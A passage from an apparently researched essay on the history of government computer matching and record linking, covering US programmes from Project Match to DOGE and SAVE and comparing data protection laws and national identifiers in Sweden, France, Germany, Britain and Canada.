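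The project also tested the Privacy Act, then less than three years old. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the government had not collected its payroll data "with a view toward detecting welfare abuses", and that nobody had reason to suspect any particular employee. The Department of Defense did not want to release its tapes either. Both gave way to a Secretary who was determined to run the match. The Commission decided that the welfare department could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Department of Defense declared a new "routine use" for its records.

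### The case for matching and the case against it

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was among the most careful defenders of computer matching. Campbell (1982), in *Computer Matching to Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs*, told a Senate subcommittee that the benefits generally far outweighed the costs. In 1976 GAO compared payments of Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, with those from two other federal agencies, and found errors worth more than $60 million a year. The Social Security Administration then made the comparison routine, and Campbell understood that it saved over $100 million in the 1982 financial year.

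Campbell's other example was a 1978 test in which the Social Security Administration sent the tax authority the numbers of 5,000 recipients who had reported no income from bank accounts. The tax records showed that 13.5 per cent of them had such income, and the agency estimated that 2.5 per cent had more savings than the programme allowed. Scaled up, these results suggested that the programme was overpaying more than 100,000 people by a total of $122 million a year. Campbell also thought that people would be less likely to misreport their income if they knew about the checks, a benefit that would not appear in a count of recovered money.

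Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and members of the Privacy Protection Study Commission, called Project Match a "fishing expedition". It was a dragnet as the 1973 committee used the term. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that such searches usually covered welfare recipients and federal employees, whose records the government already held.

Critics also doubted that agencies were looking for losses in the main places they occurred. In 1978 the welfare department's inspector general estimated that the department was losing between $5.5 billion and $6.5 billion a year, but attributed only 3 per cent of this, or under $200 million, to fraud by claimants, and the rest to mismanagement and misuse of programmes. This is a good argument against presenting matching as a cure for government waste, but a weaker one against Campbell, whose figures included honest mistakes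 as well as fraud.

The strongest evidence of harm came from Massachusetts, which compared its welfare rolls with bank records in 1982. The comparison identified about 600 people whose accounts seemed to exceed the limit for welfare, and the state sent termination notices to about 160 of them before anyone had checked what the matches meant. More than 110 of those notices were based on mistakes, such as using a wrong Social Security number or counting money that a family was lawfully holding in trust for a funeral.

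Agencies rarely collected the evidence needed to settle whether matching saved money. When the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed them, only 3 of the 37 agency units that took part in matching had compared costs and benefits beforehand, and 4 had done so afterwards. GAO noted critics' view that some matches might cost more than they recovered once all costs were included. Checking matches by hand was the largest cost and the hardest to estimate, so savings claims that omitted it could be badly wrong.

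### How fast matching grew

Nobody knew exactly how many matches agencies were running. The Office of Technology Assessment collected the existing counts in 1986 and added its own survey, which 12 of the 13 cabinet departments and 20 independent agencies answered.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Federal matches connected with benefits before 1976 | 2 |
| GAO | Federal matches connected with benefits by May 1984 | 126, of which 38 recurred |
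| GAO | State matching projects by October 1982 | More than 1,200 |
| President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency | Matches that agencies chose to report | 77 in 1982, 162 in 1984, 108 in 1986 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Reports of matching programmes it received, 1979–84 | 56 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Federal matching programmes, 1980 to April 1985 | 110 programmes, with either 553 or about 700 matches |

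The last row has two totals because the Office of Technology Assessment gave one figure in its summary and another in its text. The office found that the yearly number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, an increase of roughly 30 per cent a year. Agencies supplied record counts for only a fifth of the matches, but those matches alone involved more than two billion separate records. Because agencies used many records repeatedly, the computers made over seven billion comparisons.

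Agencies sometimes left matches out of their official reports. They did not have to report a match that used only their own files, or a new one they thought an earlier notice already covered. GAO reviewed six agencies and found that five had given the Office of Management and Budget inaccurate data on how much matching they did. The true number of matches was several times higher than the 56 reported.

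The apparent decline between 1984 and 1986 is also misleading. Several large departments did not answer the last request, and many agencies had begun to check people when they applied instead of comparing whole files later. Campbell had recommended this because it is cheaper to prevent a mistaken payment than to recover one. The official definition of matching excluded checks on individual applicants, so as linking became a normal step in handling applications, some of it was no longer counted.

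These figures date the change to between 1977 and about 1985, well after the 1973 committee's "next few years" had ended. Cheaper computing explains only part of it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) gives the average cost of 100,000 calculations on large IBM computers as 12 cents in 1964, one cent in 1970 and a quarter of a cent in 1980. The price fell twelvefold in the six years before 1970 but only fourfold in the next ten (a little over eightfold after inflation). The committee was right that no dramatic breakthrough was coming. By the mid-1970s a computer could already compare millions of records at an acceptable price, so even modest further savings helped.

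Demand for matching had changed more. From 1976 Congress set up inspectors general in federal agencies to look for fraud and waste. Budget deficits then made savings urgent, and President Ronald Reagan's administration promoted matching through a special council. Clarke thinks the spread of matching looked more like a fashion than rational management, citing a GAO study that found the general climate of opinion was a main cause. That is somewhat unfair, since the same study also listed better technology and reports of large savings among the reasons. But agencies that seldom measured costs could not have known which reports of savings to believe.

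Technical barriers remained. Campbell complained in 1982 that agencies still recorded the same facts in incompatible ways, eight years after GAO had urged them to adopt common standards. Poor data also made every match more expensive to verify. These problems slowed particular projects, but record linking still grew overall because agencies could start with compatible files.

### Proposals for a central file

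Matching can be done without creating a new file, which makes it different from the dossier bank that people feared in the 1960s. But officials also proposed permanent central files. GAO's *Review of the National Recipient System* (1979) describes a computerised system that would have checked AFDC applicants in every state against other records, at an estimated cost of $38 million over five years. In 1985 GAO judged that a federal file of everyone's wages would be feasible and relatively inexpensive. All 41 states that collected quarterly wage data said they could send copies on tape.

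Congress eventually created such a file for a different purpose. A 1996 welfare law set up the National Directory of New Hires, which opened in 1997 and collects wage records from across the country to trace parents who owe child support. Congress later let officials use it to find people who had defaulted on student loans and to check the incomes of tenants in subsidised housing. Each extension had an obvious use and Congress voted for it, but Congress never debated the resulting national wage database as a single proposal.

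### How "routine use" let sharing grow

Agencies largely decide which disclosures qualify as compatible under the Privacy Act's exception for compatible "routine uses". To create a routine use, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and allows 30 days for comments. It does not need approval from a court or an independent regulator. If it decides that an existing notice already covers a new disclosure, it does not have to publish anything.

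This procedure allowed ten kinds of disclosure in Project Match, including payroll data going to the welfare department, welfare data going to employers, and suspicious cases going to prosecutors. Lawyers justified each one separately. Several justifications relied on routine use, one on the inspector general's powers, and another on the Privacy Act not applying to states. No official had to decide whether Congress would have approved of the whole arrangement.

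The Office of Management and Budget was supposed to oversee the act, but it told a congressman that deciding whether purposes were compatible was "ultimately largely a matter of judgment". Clarke argues that agencies first treated their own efficiency as a routine use, and then the efficiency of the whole federal government. On that reading, almost any disclosure qualifies, because almost any agency can save time or money by seeing another's records. The office was also unlikely to be an impartial overseer, since its main job was to control spending and it strongly supported matching.

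Public opinion followed a similar pattern. In a 1979 survey cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, 87 per cent of Americans thought the government was justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records. In 1983, 78 per cent said a master file of personal information would violate their privacy. A person can consistently support one useful check and oppose a file on everyone. But a government that asks only about individual checks may get approval for each one, the danger the Privacy Protection Study Commission described in 1977.

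The Tax Reform Act of 1976 set a stricter rule for tax records, making them confidential except for purposes that Congress had listed. In 1983 a federal appeals court found that none of these exceptions allowed the Social Security Administration to use the records to check benefit claims. The judge said Congress had spoken "with two separate minds", because it had also told the agency to verify claims as thoroughly as possible. Congress settled the conflict in 1984 by ordering the tax authority to share the data.

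The tax rule held an agency back even after the technical barriers had fallen, which is good evidence for Westin and Baker's view that law and custom could restrain computerised offices. The rule lasted only until Congress wanted the savings, but it forced legislators to make an explicit decision, whereas the Department of Defense decided for itself to release its payroll tapes for Project Match. The 1984 law also required officials to verify information independently and to let people contest the findings before cutting anyone's benefits.

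### How the Social Security number spread

Most matches depended on the Social Security number, whose spread the 1973 committee had advised Congress to halt. These were the main steps that widened its use after the first numbers were issued in 1936:

| Year | Law or order | New use |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Order by President Franklin Roosevelt | Any federal agency that sets up new account numbers for people must use it |
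| 1961 | Civil Service Commission decision and a tax law | Identifying federal employees and taxpayers |
| 1975 | Federal welfare regulation | AFDC applicants, including children |
| 1976 | Tax Reform Act | States may demand it for taxes, welfare, driving licences and vehicle registration |
| 1981 | Food stamp amendments | Every member of a household that receives food stamps |
| 1982 | Debt Collection Act | Applicants for federal loans |
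| 1984 | Deficit Reduction Act | Income checks in AFDC, Medicaid, unemployment benefit and food stamps |
| 1986 | Tax Reform Act | Dependants aged five or over on a tax return |
| 1996 | Welfare reform act | Applications for driving, professional and marriage licences |

Seven of the nine steps came after the committee's report. The 1976 law is the most striking, because it came less than two years after the Privacy Act gave people a limited right to refuse to give their number. Congress took most of these steps openly, whereas the committee had worried about drift through many small administrative choices. Congress acted on one programme at a time and never voted on whether the country should have a universal identifier.

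The federal regulation did not immediately produce reliable identification numbers. Bernstein (1978), in *Duplicate Welfare Payments in New York Jurisdictions*, describes GAO's search for people claiming AFDC twice in New York City and three nearby counties. Nearly two years after the regulation took effect, 18 per cent of the 1.09 million recipients had no number on file. The computer found about 4,000 cases of repeated numbers, but most of those that officials checked were mistakes. New York City investigated 379 numbers that also appeared in another county and closed or reduced payments in four cases.

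GAO had hoped to work around the gaps by comparing names, birth dates and addresses, as Fellegi and Sunter's method would allow. It gave up because the four offices recorded these details differently. New York City, for example, stored only the month and year of birth. A statistician could in principle have allowed for the missing day, which removes only about five bits of evidence. But someone would have had to reconcile all the formats first, and it was easier to require everyone to supply a number.

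The number could also reveal errors that would have been impractical to find by visiting homes. After the 1986 law took effect, Americans claimed about seven million fewer dependants on their tax returns. Some of the missing dependants were probably real children whose parents had not yet obtained numbers for them, but many had never existed or had appeared on two parents' returns.

Congress later reversed some of the spread of the Social Security number, mainly because criminals were using stolen numbers to open accounts. In 2004 it barred states from displaying the number on driving licences, and in 2015 it ordered Medicare to remove the number from its cards. These changes made the number harder to steal from a wallet but did little to limit record linking, because agencies kept it in their files.

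### The matching law of 1988

Congress responded to the growth of matching with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. For each matching programme, an agency now needs a written agreement that states the programme's purpose, legal authority and expected savings. A Data Integrity Board of the agency's senior officials must approve the agreement. The Act also addressed the mistake Massachusetts had made by normally requiring officials to check the information independently and give people a chance to reply before cutting their benefits.

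GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the boards had not cancelled any existing programme or refused any new one as a result of the process. GAO saw no evidence that the boards used the privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match, and agencies calculated costs and benefits in very different ways. GAO also found that agencies did not give proposals full and earnest reviews, so the lack of refusals is unlikely to mean that weak proposals never reached the boards.

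The law covers only matches that administer federal benefits or use federal personnel and payroll records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* (2022). Within those limits, matching became a permanent part of government. The Social Security Administration, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security all use it, and some programmes compare millions of records. The law gave people facing a benefit cut better protection, but it largely let the agencies that wanted matching decide how much of it to do.

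### Data consolidation in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit meant to cut waste and modernise federal computing, and told agencies to give it access to their unclassified records. On 20 March he signed an executive order against "information silos", directing agencies to remove guidance that obstructed the sharing of unclassified data and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Earlier administrations had generally approved links for particular programmes, whereas this order made sharing the default across the government. The order did not create a central file and could not repeal the Privacy Act.

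The government's case resembled Califano's, but with much larger sums. GAO had estimated that agencies made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, and that fraud cost the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. The first figure includes payments that only lacked the right paperwork, so the government could not recover all of it with better data. The argument is still sound, because an office cannot know that a claimant has died or found a job if only another office has that information.

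The main lawsuits over DOGE concerned a different Privacy Act exception, which lets an agency's employees see records they need for their work. Unions and other groups argued that DOGE's staff had not shown why they needed files that identified millions of people. The government replied that the staff could not find fraud or replace old systems without those files.

The courts disagreed about whether DOGE could have access to personal records. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred DOGE's team from most personal records at the Social Security Administration. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 6 June, so the team could use the records while the case continued. Three days later a judge in New York found that the Office of Personnel Management had probably broken the law by opening its records to DOGE. In August a federal appeals court threw out another injunction, which had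 covered three agencies. All of these rulings concerned temporary orders, so they determined who could see the data in the meantime but did not finally settle whether the access was lawful.

In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security controls. The agency said the data were safe. In January 2026 the government told the Maryland court about a separate incident, in which DOGE team members had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not establish what they had put there. That admission shows that the agency had lost track of some of its own data, though it does not prove Borges's allegation.

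The expansion of SAVE is the clearest example of record linking that officials actually built. Agencies had used this immigration database since the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and officials had generally needed a person's immigration number to search it. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records, so that states could search by Social Security number and submit long lists of names at once. Officials could then use SAVE to check the citizenship of people born in the United States, most of whom had never had an immigration file. The department published formal notice of the changes at the end of October, months after states had begun using the new version.

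Supporters wanted to use SAVE to find non-citizens on the electoral rolls. Texas ran more than 18 million registered voters through it in 2025 and identified 2,724 as possible non-citizens, or about one in 6,600. In Travis County, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already proved their citizenship. One likely cause is that Social Security records do not always show when an immigrant has become a citizen. Like the National Driver Register, SAVE was used to search a whole population for something rare.

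SAVE queries connected systems, which is closer to the networks O'Neill expected in 1971 than to a single master file. Opponents argue that the practical difference is shrinking. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (February 2026), from the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, alleges that the government was merging immigration enforcement data with information from the tax, Social Security and health insurance agencies. It also describes her inquiries into the Department of Agriculture's consolidation of data on food stamp applicants. These are a political opponent's claims, and they do not establish that anyone had assembled one file on every American.

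Trahan's office proposed replacing the Privacy Act's exceptions for routine uses and for employees who need a record for their work with a list of permitted purposes. It also proposed more scrutiny of riskier uses, compensation for non-financial harm, and a new watchdog that answers to Congress. The office criticised the Act for making harmless uses of data needlessly difficult, a complaint that people who want more sharing could accept. The proposals are recommendations for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and not yet a bill.

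Without a routine-use exception, the Department of Defense could not have approved its own part in Project Match by publishing a notice. The food stamp, loan and tax checks of the 1980s would still have gone ahead, because Congress authorised them.

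## How countries that legislated differently fared

The US Congress began to regulate computer matching only in 1988. Other countries passed broader laws, some earlier and some later, so comparing countries gives a rough test of whether the warnings changed what governments did. If so, agencies should have linked files later, or less, in the countries that acted on the warnings most firmly.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee predicted several of these laws in an appendix to its 1973 report. It thought West Germany would probably pass a fairly strong federal law during 1973, France would do nothing definitive before about mid-1974, and Britain would eventually get legal safeguards. West Germany passed its law in 1977, France in 1978 and Britain in 1984. The committee was right that all three would legislate, but its prediction for West Germany, the only country for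 which it gave a year for passage, was more than three years too early.

### Sweden licensed its registers and kept its number

Sweden had a universal identifier before it had government computers. Paulsson (2017) writes in *The welfare state that wanted to keep track of its citizens* that the state introduced the number in 1947 to identify everybody for any purpose, whereas the American and British numbers began as tools for particular welfare schemes. Nilsson (1979), in *System of Identity Numbers in The Swedish Population Register*, lists its uses by the end of the 1970s, including conscription, social insurance, schools, hospitals, passports, driving licences and bank accounts. Nilsson was an official at the National Tax Board, which ran the system.

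The public dispute began with the census of October 1970. The questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965 (Ilshammar 2007, *When Computers Became Dangerous*). Critics objected mainly to what computers could do with the answers, and to the government's practice of selling personal data. In a survey that autumn by Statistics Sweden, the agency under attack, 13 per cent of people said they had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, but 35 per cent saw a risk that the data would leak.

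In spring 1972 the three non-socialist parties and the Communists blocked funding for a central population register until Sweden had a data law. A government committee proposed one that June in its report *Data and Privacy*, and parliament adopted the Data Act, the first national law of its kind, in April 1973. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions and withdraw the licence.

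Ilshammar describes the act as a compromise. Some critics had wanted to ban such registers or the personal number, but Statistics Sweden and other agencies depended on both. The act restricted access to personal data, "at least on paper", while the registers went on growing. It also had a large gap. Registers that the government or parliament had ordered needed no licence, although the Board supervised them (von Brunken, 1979, *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden*).

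In 1973 the government forecast that Sweden's roughly 4,000 computerised registers of people would increase by about 500 a year, which would have made about 7,000 by 1979. By then the Board had received about 20,000 licence applications. Some may have concerned changes to existing registers, but even if half did, the forecast was too low. The Board had dealt with 18,000 applications, about a dozen every working day, and had put 65 per cent of them through a simplified procedure, so it cannot have examined most of them closely.

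The act did little to slow record linkage. By 1979 the tax office was checking people's declared incomes against other files, and the welfare authorities were looking for undeserved benefits. Officials could fully combine the population, tax and property files. A government commission considered restricting or abolishing the personal number, but decided its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. In *Motion 1978/79:2324*, Turesson complained to parliament that nearly all state systems followed the same design, with large central registers and directly connected terminals. In the late 1970s the state also set up a central register of names and addresses, less than ten years after parliament had blocked the earlier plan.

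Sweden's Data Act gave people the right to a free copy of their record once a year and required the keepers of registers to correct mistakes. Regeringen's *Personuppgiftslag* (1997) proposed the law that replaced it, to bring Sweden into line with a European Union directive.

### France restricted the number

France also had a national number, which grew out of a population file that the wartime government began in 1940. In the early 1970s the national statistics institute, INSEE, put its register of these numbers on magnetic tape. The planners of the project, called SAFARI, wanted every public file to use the same number. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported the project under a headline about hunting the French. Eight days later the prime minister banned new links between the computer systems of different ministries. According to Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté*, the government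 also renamed the project and appointed a commission that, unlike earlier expert groups, worked in public.

The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), usually called the Tricot commission after Bernard Tricot, who led the drafting, looked for cases in which computers had already harmed people's liberties and found few. It gave much the same reasons as Westin and Baker had in America, that computers were new and officials kept to their old habits of secrecy. But the commission did not rely on those habits to prevent future harm, because it had also looked at what agencies were planning. The health insurance funds had computer records on 10 million people and were heading for 30 million, and the number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974. The commission expected that within a few years agencies would build large systems combining data from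 many sources and link at least some of them.

The commission hesitated over whether to ban a common number. It accepted that the more agencies shared a number, the easier and more tempting it would be to link their files. But it concluded that a ban would give people a rather "illusory" guarantee. Most public files already contained a name and postal address, and companies were selling software that could match files on those details.

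The commission proposed to regulate the exchange of data. A public body would have to declare in a formal legal act which other systems its computers would exchange data with, and a supervisory body would review the plan first. It wanted a separate number only for the most sensitive data, especially on health. The commission admitted that this would not stop a determined programmer, but thought an unusual number would remind staff that the records were especially secret.

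The law of January 1978 restricted the number more than the commission had proposed. An agency could use the national register only if the government issued a decree, after hearing the opinion of a new data protection authority, the CNIL. The CNIL then worked to confine the number mainly to social security and employment, a restriction that lasted about 20 years. In 1998 parliament let the tax authorities use the number, and in 2006 it created a shared directory of people receiving social benefits. A law of 2016 made the number the identifier for health records, the use the commission had most wanted to prevent.

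The large files that the commission predicted soon appeared, but the links it predicted between them took decades. The commission helped cause this delay by recommending the review that agencies then had to pass.

### Germany refused a number and later adopted one

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. Its commissioner had limited means of finding out what was going on, and discovered that a university clinic had a computer by reading a newspaper report about a fire. The federal government planned to give every resident a 12-digit personal number, but dropped the plan after a committee of the federal parliament rejected it in 1976. In 1983 the Constitutional Court, ruling on a disputed census, held that people had a basic right to decide how others used their personal data, and that only a clear law in the public interest could limit this right.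 East Germany had introduced a personal number in 1970, which Germany abolished after reunification.

German officials still joined files, even though the country had refused a national identification number. In 1979 the federal police suspected that members of the Red Army Faction, a terrorist group, were paying their electricity bills in cash under false names. The police took a list of cash-paying customers in Frankfurt and removed everyone whose name appeared in official registers. From the few names left, they found a wanted man, Rolf Heissler. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the police searched data on millions of people in a similar way and found no terrorists. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that they could do this only when there was a concrete danger.

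In Germany, a universal identification number returned through the tax system. From 2007 the tax authorities gave every resident a lifelong tax number, and in 2021 parliament passed a law that made it a general number for public administration. *Verwaltungsmodernisierung und Datenschutz sind kein Widerspruch*, a statement by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, counts 56 important registers that would use the number to exchange, compare and link data. This is a clear case of institutional drift, although parliament approved the change openly.

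According to Leder (2025), in *Umsetzung der Registermodernisierung im Meldewesen*, the number is officially meant to help offices assign records to the right person, improve data quality and save people from submitting documents the state already has. The law includes safeguards, such as an online service where people can see which offices have exchanged their data. Critics preferred Austria's system, which derives a different number for each area of government, so that two offices cannot simply compare their lists.

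Germany was still introducing the identification number at the end of 2026. The main provisions took effect in August 2023, and the registers had five years to adopt it. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung's *Bekanntmachung über das Vorliegen der technischen Voraussetzungen für die Verarbeitung der Identifikationsnummer* (2025) extended it to records of births, marriages and deaths from 1 November 2025. Pension and accident insurance followed in March 2026.

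There were also plans to use the tax ID in Germany's land registers. The lawyers' association, Deutscher Anwaltverein, raised no objection in *Der DAV äußert keine Einwände gegen die Verwendung der Steuer-ID im Grundbuchwesen* (2026). But some organisations still opposed the number itself. Innovationsverbund Öffentliche Gesundheit's *Rechtssichere Umsetzung der Registermodernisierung im Rahmen des Registermodernisierungsgesetzes* (2026) argued that newer technology would make the number unnecessary and that parliament should withdraw it.

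### Britain legislated late

Britain's first inquiry, the Younger committee, could study only private organisations. In 1972 it decided that the threat from computers did not justify the laws that members of parliament had drafted, and it asked the industry to adopt ten principles voluntarily. The British Computer Society put them into a professional code, but only about a third of the country's computer professionals belonged to the society.

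The government reviewed its own computers separately. In 1973 a minister, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the results would be published later that year (Hansard, 1973), but they did not appear until December 1975. A second committee, under Norman Lindop, covered government as well as business. In 1978 it recommended an independent authority that would write binding codes for different kinds of record-keeper. Parliament passed a simpler law in 1984, with a registrar and one general set of principles. By then a European convention allowed other countries to stop sending personal data to Britain. That threat to trade probably did more to bring about the law than either committee's warnings.

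British governments have found it much harder to introduce identity cards than to link files. A 2006 law set up a National Identity Register, but a new government abolished it in 2010 and destroyed the data. In September 2025 ministers announced a digital identity that people would have to use to prove their right to work, but in January 2026 they dropped the plan to make it compulsory. Since 1996, public auditors have regularly compared the payrolls, pensions and benefit claims of many public bodies to find fraud. They could do this without identity cards because the files already contained names, addresses and often National Insurance numbers.

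### Canada took a linked file apart

Canada's task force concluded in 1972 that computers were far from causing a social crisis over privacy. It warned that one could develop as the volume of records and the public's expectations of privacy rose, but gave no date. *The Nature of Privacy*, a background study for the task force by Weisstub and Gotlieb, observed that ministers, not the public, had pressed for an inquiry. The task force proposed a commissioner or ombudsman. Parliament created a Privacy Commissioner in 1977 and passed a fuller Privacy Act that took effect in 1983. The commissioner could investigate and publish, but could not order a department to change its records.

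In May 2000 Canada's privacy commissioner, Bruce Phillips, reported that the federal employment department had built a Longitudinal Labour Force File. It combined tax, welfare, immigration and employment records and held up to 2,000 pieces of information about a person. It covered more than 33 million people, more than the country's population, because it kept records of people who had died or left the country. Tens of thousands of Canadians asked to see their files. Within weeks the minister announced that the department would dismantle the file and return the tax data.

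This file is the closest thing to a test of the argument over the American National Data Center. The department used it to study whether employment programmes worked, which is what Edgar Dunn had wanted such a centre to do. The file also kept accumulating data about individuals, and the public knew little about it. But the department said it had obeyed the Privacy Act and knew of no security breach, and Phillips did not show that anyone had used the file against a particular person. Gallagher's forecast of how such a file would grow was therefore largely accurate, but his fear that it would become a tool against individuals did not come true while the file existed.

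### How long the safeguards delayed linking

One way to measure a delay is to count the years between a government deciding to stop or restrict something and later doing something similar.

| Country | What the government stopped or restricted | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Central population register, 1972 | Central register of names and addresses, late 1970s | Under 10 years |
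| France | General use of the national number, 1978 | Use by tax authorities, 1998; law on health records, 2016 | 20 and 38 years |
| Germany | Personal number, 1976 | Tax number, 2007; law extending it to other registers, 2021 | 31 and 45 years |
| Britain | National Identity Register, 2010 | No similar register by early 2026 | At least 15 years |
| Canada | Linked labour file, 2000 | New system at the statistics agency for linking research data, 2010s | At least 10 years |

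Sweden and France make the most useful comparison because both set up a supervisory agency in the 1970s and both already had a national identification number. Swedish agencies could keep using the number for almost anything, and the linking of records continued with little interruption. French agencies needed special permission to use theirs, and its spread slowed for two decades. Restricting the number therefore seems to have been more effective than supervision alone. The Swedish Board also had to process thousands of applications, whereas France's CNIL could concentrate on the few that concerned the number.

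The German case suggests that the French commission was too quick to call a ban illusory. The commission was right that a ban could not stop a particular search, as the Frankfurt police showed three years after parliament's committee had rejected the number. But a ban can make routine linking across a whole government much harder. German officials needed a common number in 2021 to assign records to the right people, which suggests that names and addresses had not worked well enough for everyday exchanges between offices.

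The safeguards probably account for only part of these delays. Thousands of German local offices kept separate registers, often in incompatible systems, so a number might have spread slowly even if parliament had approved it in 1976. Germans also remembered how the Nazis had used population records, which likely made them both demand strict laws and resist linking in other ways. Sweden, by contrast, had kept parish registers of its whole population for about 300 years. With only five countries, nobody can separate the effect of the laws from differences like these.

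The five countries' results were also not independent of one another. The Swedish debate drew on an American book, Westin's *Privacy and Freedom*, so a success in one country could reflect a warning from another. From the 1990s, the European countries had to follow common European rules.

The timing of events in France and Canada is good evidence that warnings stopped particular projects, but there is much less evidence that the warnings prevented oppression. Sweden linked its files more freely than France or Germany and remained a democracy with strong civil liberties, which is hard to reconcile with the more extreme forecasts.

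### What Sweden gained from linking

Many of the warnings included little about what people might gain from linked records. Nilsson gives several examples. Statistics Sweden could ask fewer census questions because it could take more answers from existing registers. Doctors could discover harmful side effects of medicines by tracing the hospital records of patients who had taken them. Researchers linked the 1960 census to ten years of death records to study how mortality varied by occupation and education. Paulsson adds that the number helped people claim their new social rights and helped officials check them.

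In Denmark, which has a similar number, researchers used linked registers of vaccinations and diagnoses to study all 537,303 children born there between 1991 and 1998. Their study, published in 2002, found that autism was no more common among children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Without such registers, studying so many children would have required a long and expensive survey, and parents who had worried about the vaccine might have been more likely to answer it.

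The Commission Informatique et libertés acknowledged such benefits alongside its warnings, writing that computers could free people from tedious formalities and make taxation fairer. But it discussed these gains only in general terms, and it said little about medical research in its argument about common numbers.

The Swedish system also had drawbacks. Von Brunken notes that until shortly before 1979, the last digits of the personal number made it easy to sort immigrants by national origin. In 2013 a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept an illegal register of more than 4,000 people, most of them Roma and many of them children. *Public Registries as Tools for Realising the Swedish Welfare State* (2021) cites around 4,800 reported data incidents and asks whether people can still trust the state with their records. That count is a poor measure of harm, because an incident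 can be as minor as a letter sent to the wrong address.

Von Brunken thought Swedes accepted so many registers partly because a 1766 law let them inspect the government's records, which made the arrangement feel reciprocal. If she was right, a government that copied the Swedish number without the same openness could not expect the same trust.

The Swedish sociologist Carl-Gunnar Janson, who ran Project Metropolit, warned in 1978 that research would become impossible if the law tried to eliminate every risk to privacy. His project had followed about 15,000 people from Stockholm since the 1960s, most of whom did not know about it. When a newspaper told them in 1986, the outcry forced the researchers to remove everything that identified the participants, so nobody could add new data about them. Nearly 20 years later, other researchers used probability matching to join most of the anonymous records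 to more recent official data, without restoring the names.

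## Field studies and record checks inside computerised agencies

Laws affected which files agencies could join, but had less influence on what happened inside an office once it had a computer. Promoters in the late 1960s expected computers to combine the records of every city department, give planners better facts, let fewer clerks do more work, and bring residents into decisions. Critics feared that technicians would run the government. In the 1970s, some researchers went into city halls to test these predictions, and others compared police records with the underlying court papers.

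### Integrated city systems

In 1970 ten federal agencies, working through a committee called USAC, began paying cities to build integrated information systems. Kraemer and King (1979), in *A Requiem for USAC*, describe how the programme worked and why it ended in January 1977. Under the plan, each department would record a fact once, in the course of its ordinary work, and every other department could then use it. A building inspector's notes on a warehouse, for example, would also be available to the fire department.

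Seventy-nine cities applied and six won. Charlotte in North Carolina and Wichita Falls in Texas were to computerise the whole of city government, and the others one area each. The programme cost nearly $26 million, of which the cities paid about $6 million. Kraemer and King give these counts for four of the winners:

| City | Scope | Components planned | Components working by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
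| Charlotte | Whole city government | 108 | 15 |
| Wichita Falls | Whole city government | 115 | 17 |
| Dayton, Ohio | Finance | 11 | 10 |
| Long Beach, California | Public safety | 17 | 11 |

The narrower projects did much better, partly because they received far more extra time and money when they ran late. Even so, Dayton needed 67 person-years instead of the planned 13.5, and took five years instead of two. The social-service projects did worst. St Paul, Minnesota, would have had to win over more than 150 public and private agencies, and the programme dropped the city early. Charlotte then planned 33 social-service components and built one, while Wichita Falls planned 35 and built none.

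The designers expected to need only a few large files, on people, property, money and staff, linked by names, Social Security numbers and map references. But the cities needed five to ten times as many, because departments differed in their security, opening hours, speed and budgets. The 1973 committee had doubted that many organisations could combine systems designed separately, and these cities struggled to do so even with federal money and willing officials. Computer matching, which left each agency's own system in place, required much less change and spread soon afterwards.

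The losing cities are a useful comparison because they had wanted the same thing. Between 1970 and 1975 the average winner went from 20 working computer applications to 46, and the average loser from 16 to 43. By 1975 the winners were spending 3.27 per cent of their operating budgets on computing and the losers 1.18 per cent. The application counts give no sign that the programme made cities computerise faster, though they slightly understate the winners' progress because they leave out unfinished systems and ignore how well the applications fitted together.

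The promoters had also hoped that other cities would copy the results, which would have justified the cost several times over. By 1979 Kraemer and King knew of only 15 transfers, seven of them from Dayton's fairly simple finance system. Nobody had copied a whole-city system. The project's documentation, meant to make copying easy, filled 72 feet of shelving and had no guide.

### Planning and staff savings

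Ordinary office records helped planners in Wichita Falls study neighbourhoods, choose sites for public buildings and apply for federal grants. But few cities had enough analysts to do much of this, and senior managers had little time to find the right data and check that they were current.

The evidence on savings is thinner. An independent study of selected applications found a net benefit to the cities only when it excluded federal spending on research and development. The winners' computing departments grew from 27 employees to 47 on average. Kraemer and King do not say how many clerks the systems replaced elsewhere, so their figures cannot show whether total staffing fell. Local governments nationwide employed about a third more people in 1980 than in 1970, mostly for reasons unrelated to computers, and that growth could easily have hidden a modest saving in clerical work.

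### Who gained influence

Kenneth Kraemer had worked as a consultant on the federal programme. In *Rob Kling Remembered* (Kraemer, 2004), he recalls visiting the losing cities to keep their goodwill and finding that some were doing better than the winners. He suggested that the programme fund research into why, but it did not, because the answer might have threatened it. The National Science Foundation instead paid for a broader study, which Kraemer ran at the University of California, Irvine, with the political scientist James Danziger, the computer scientist Rob Kling, William Dutton and others.

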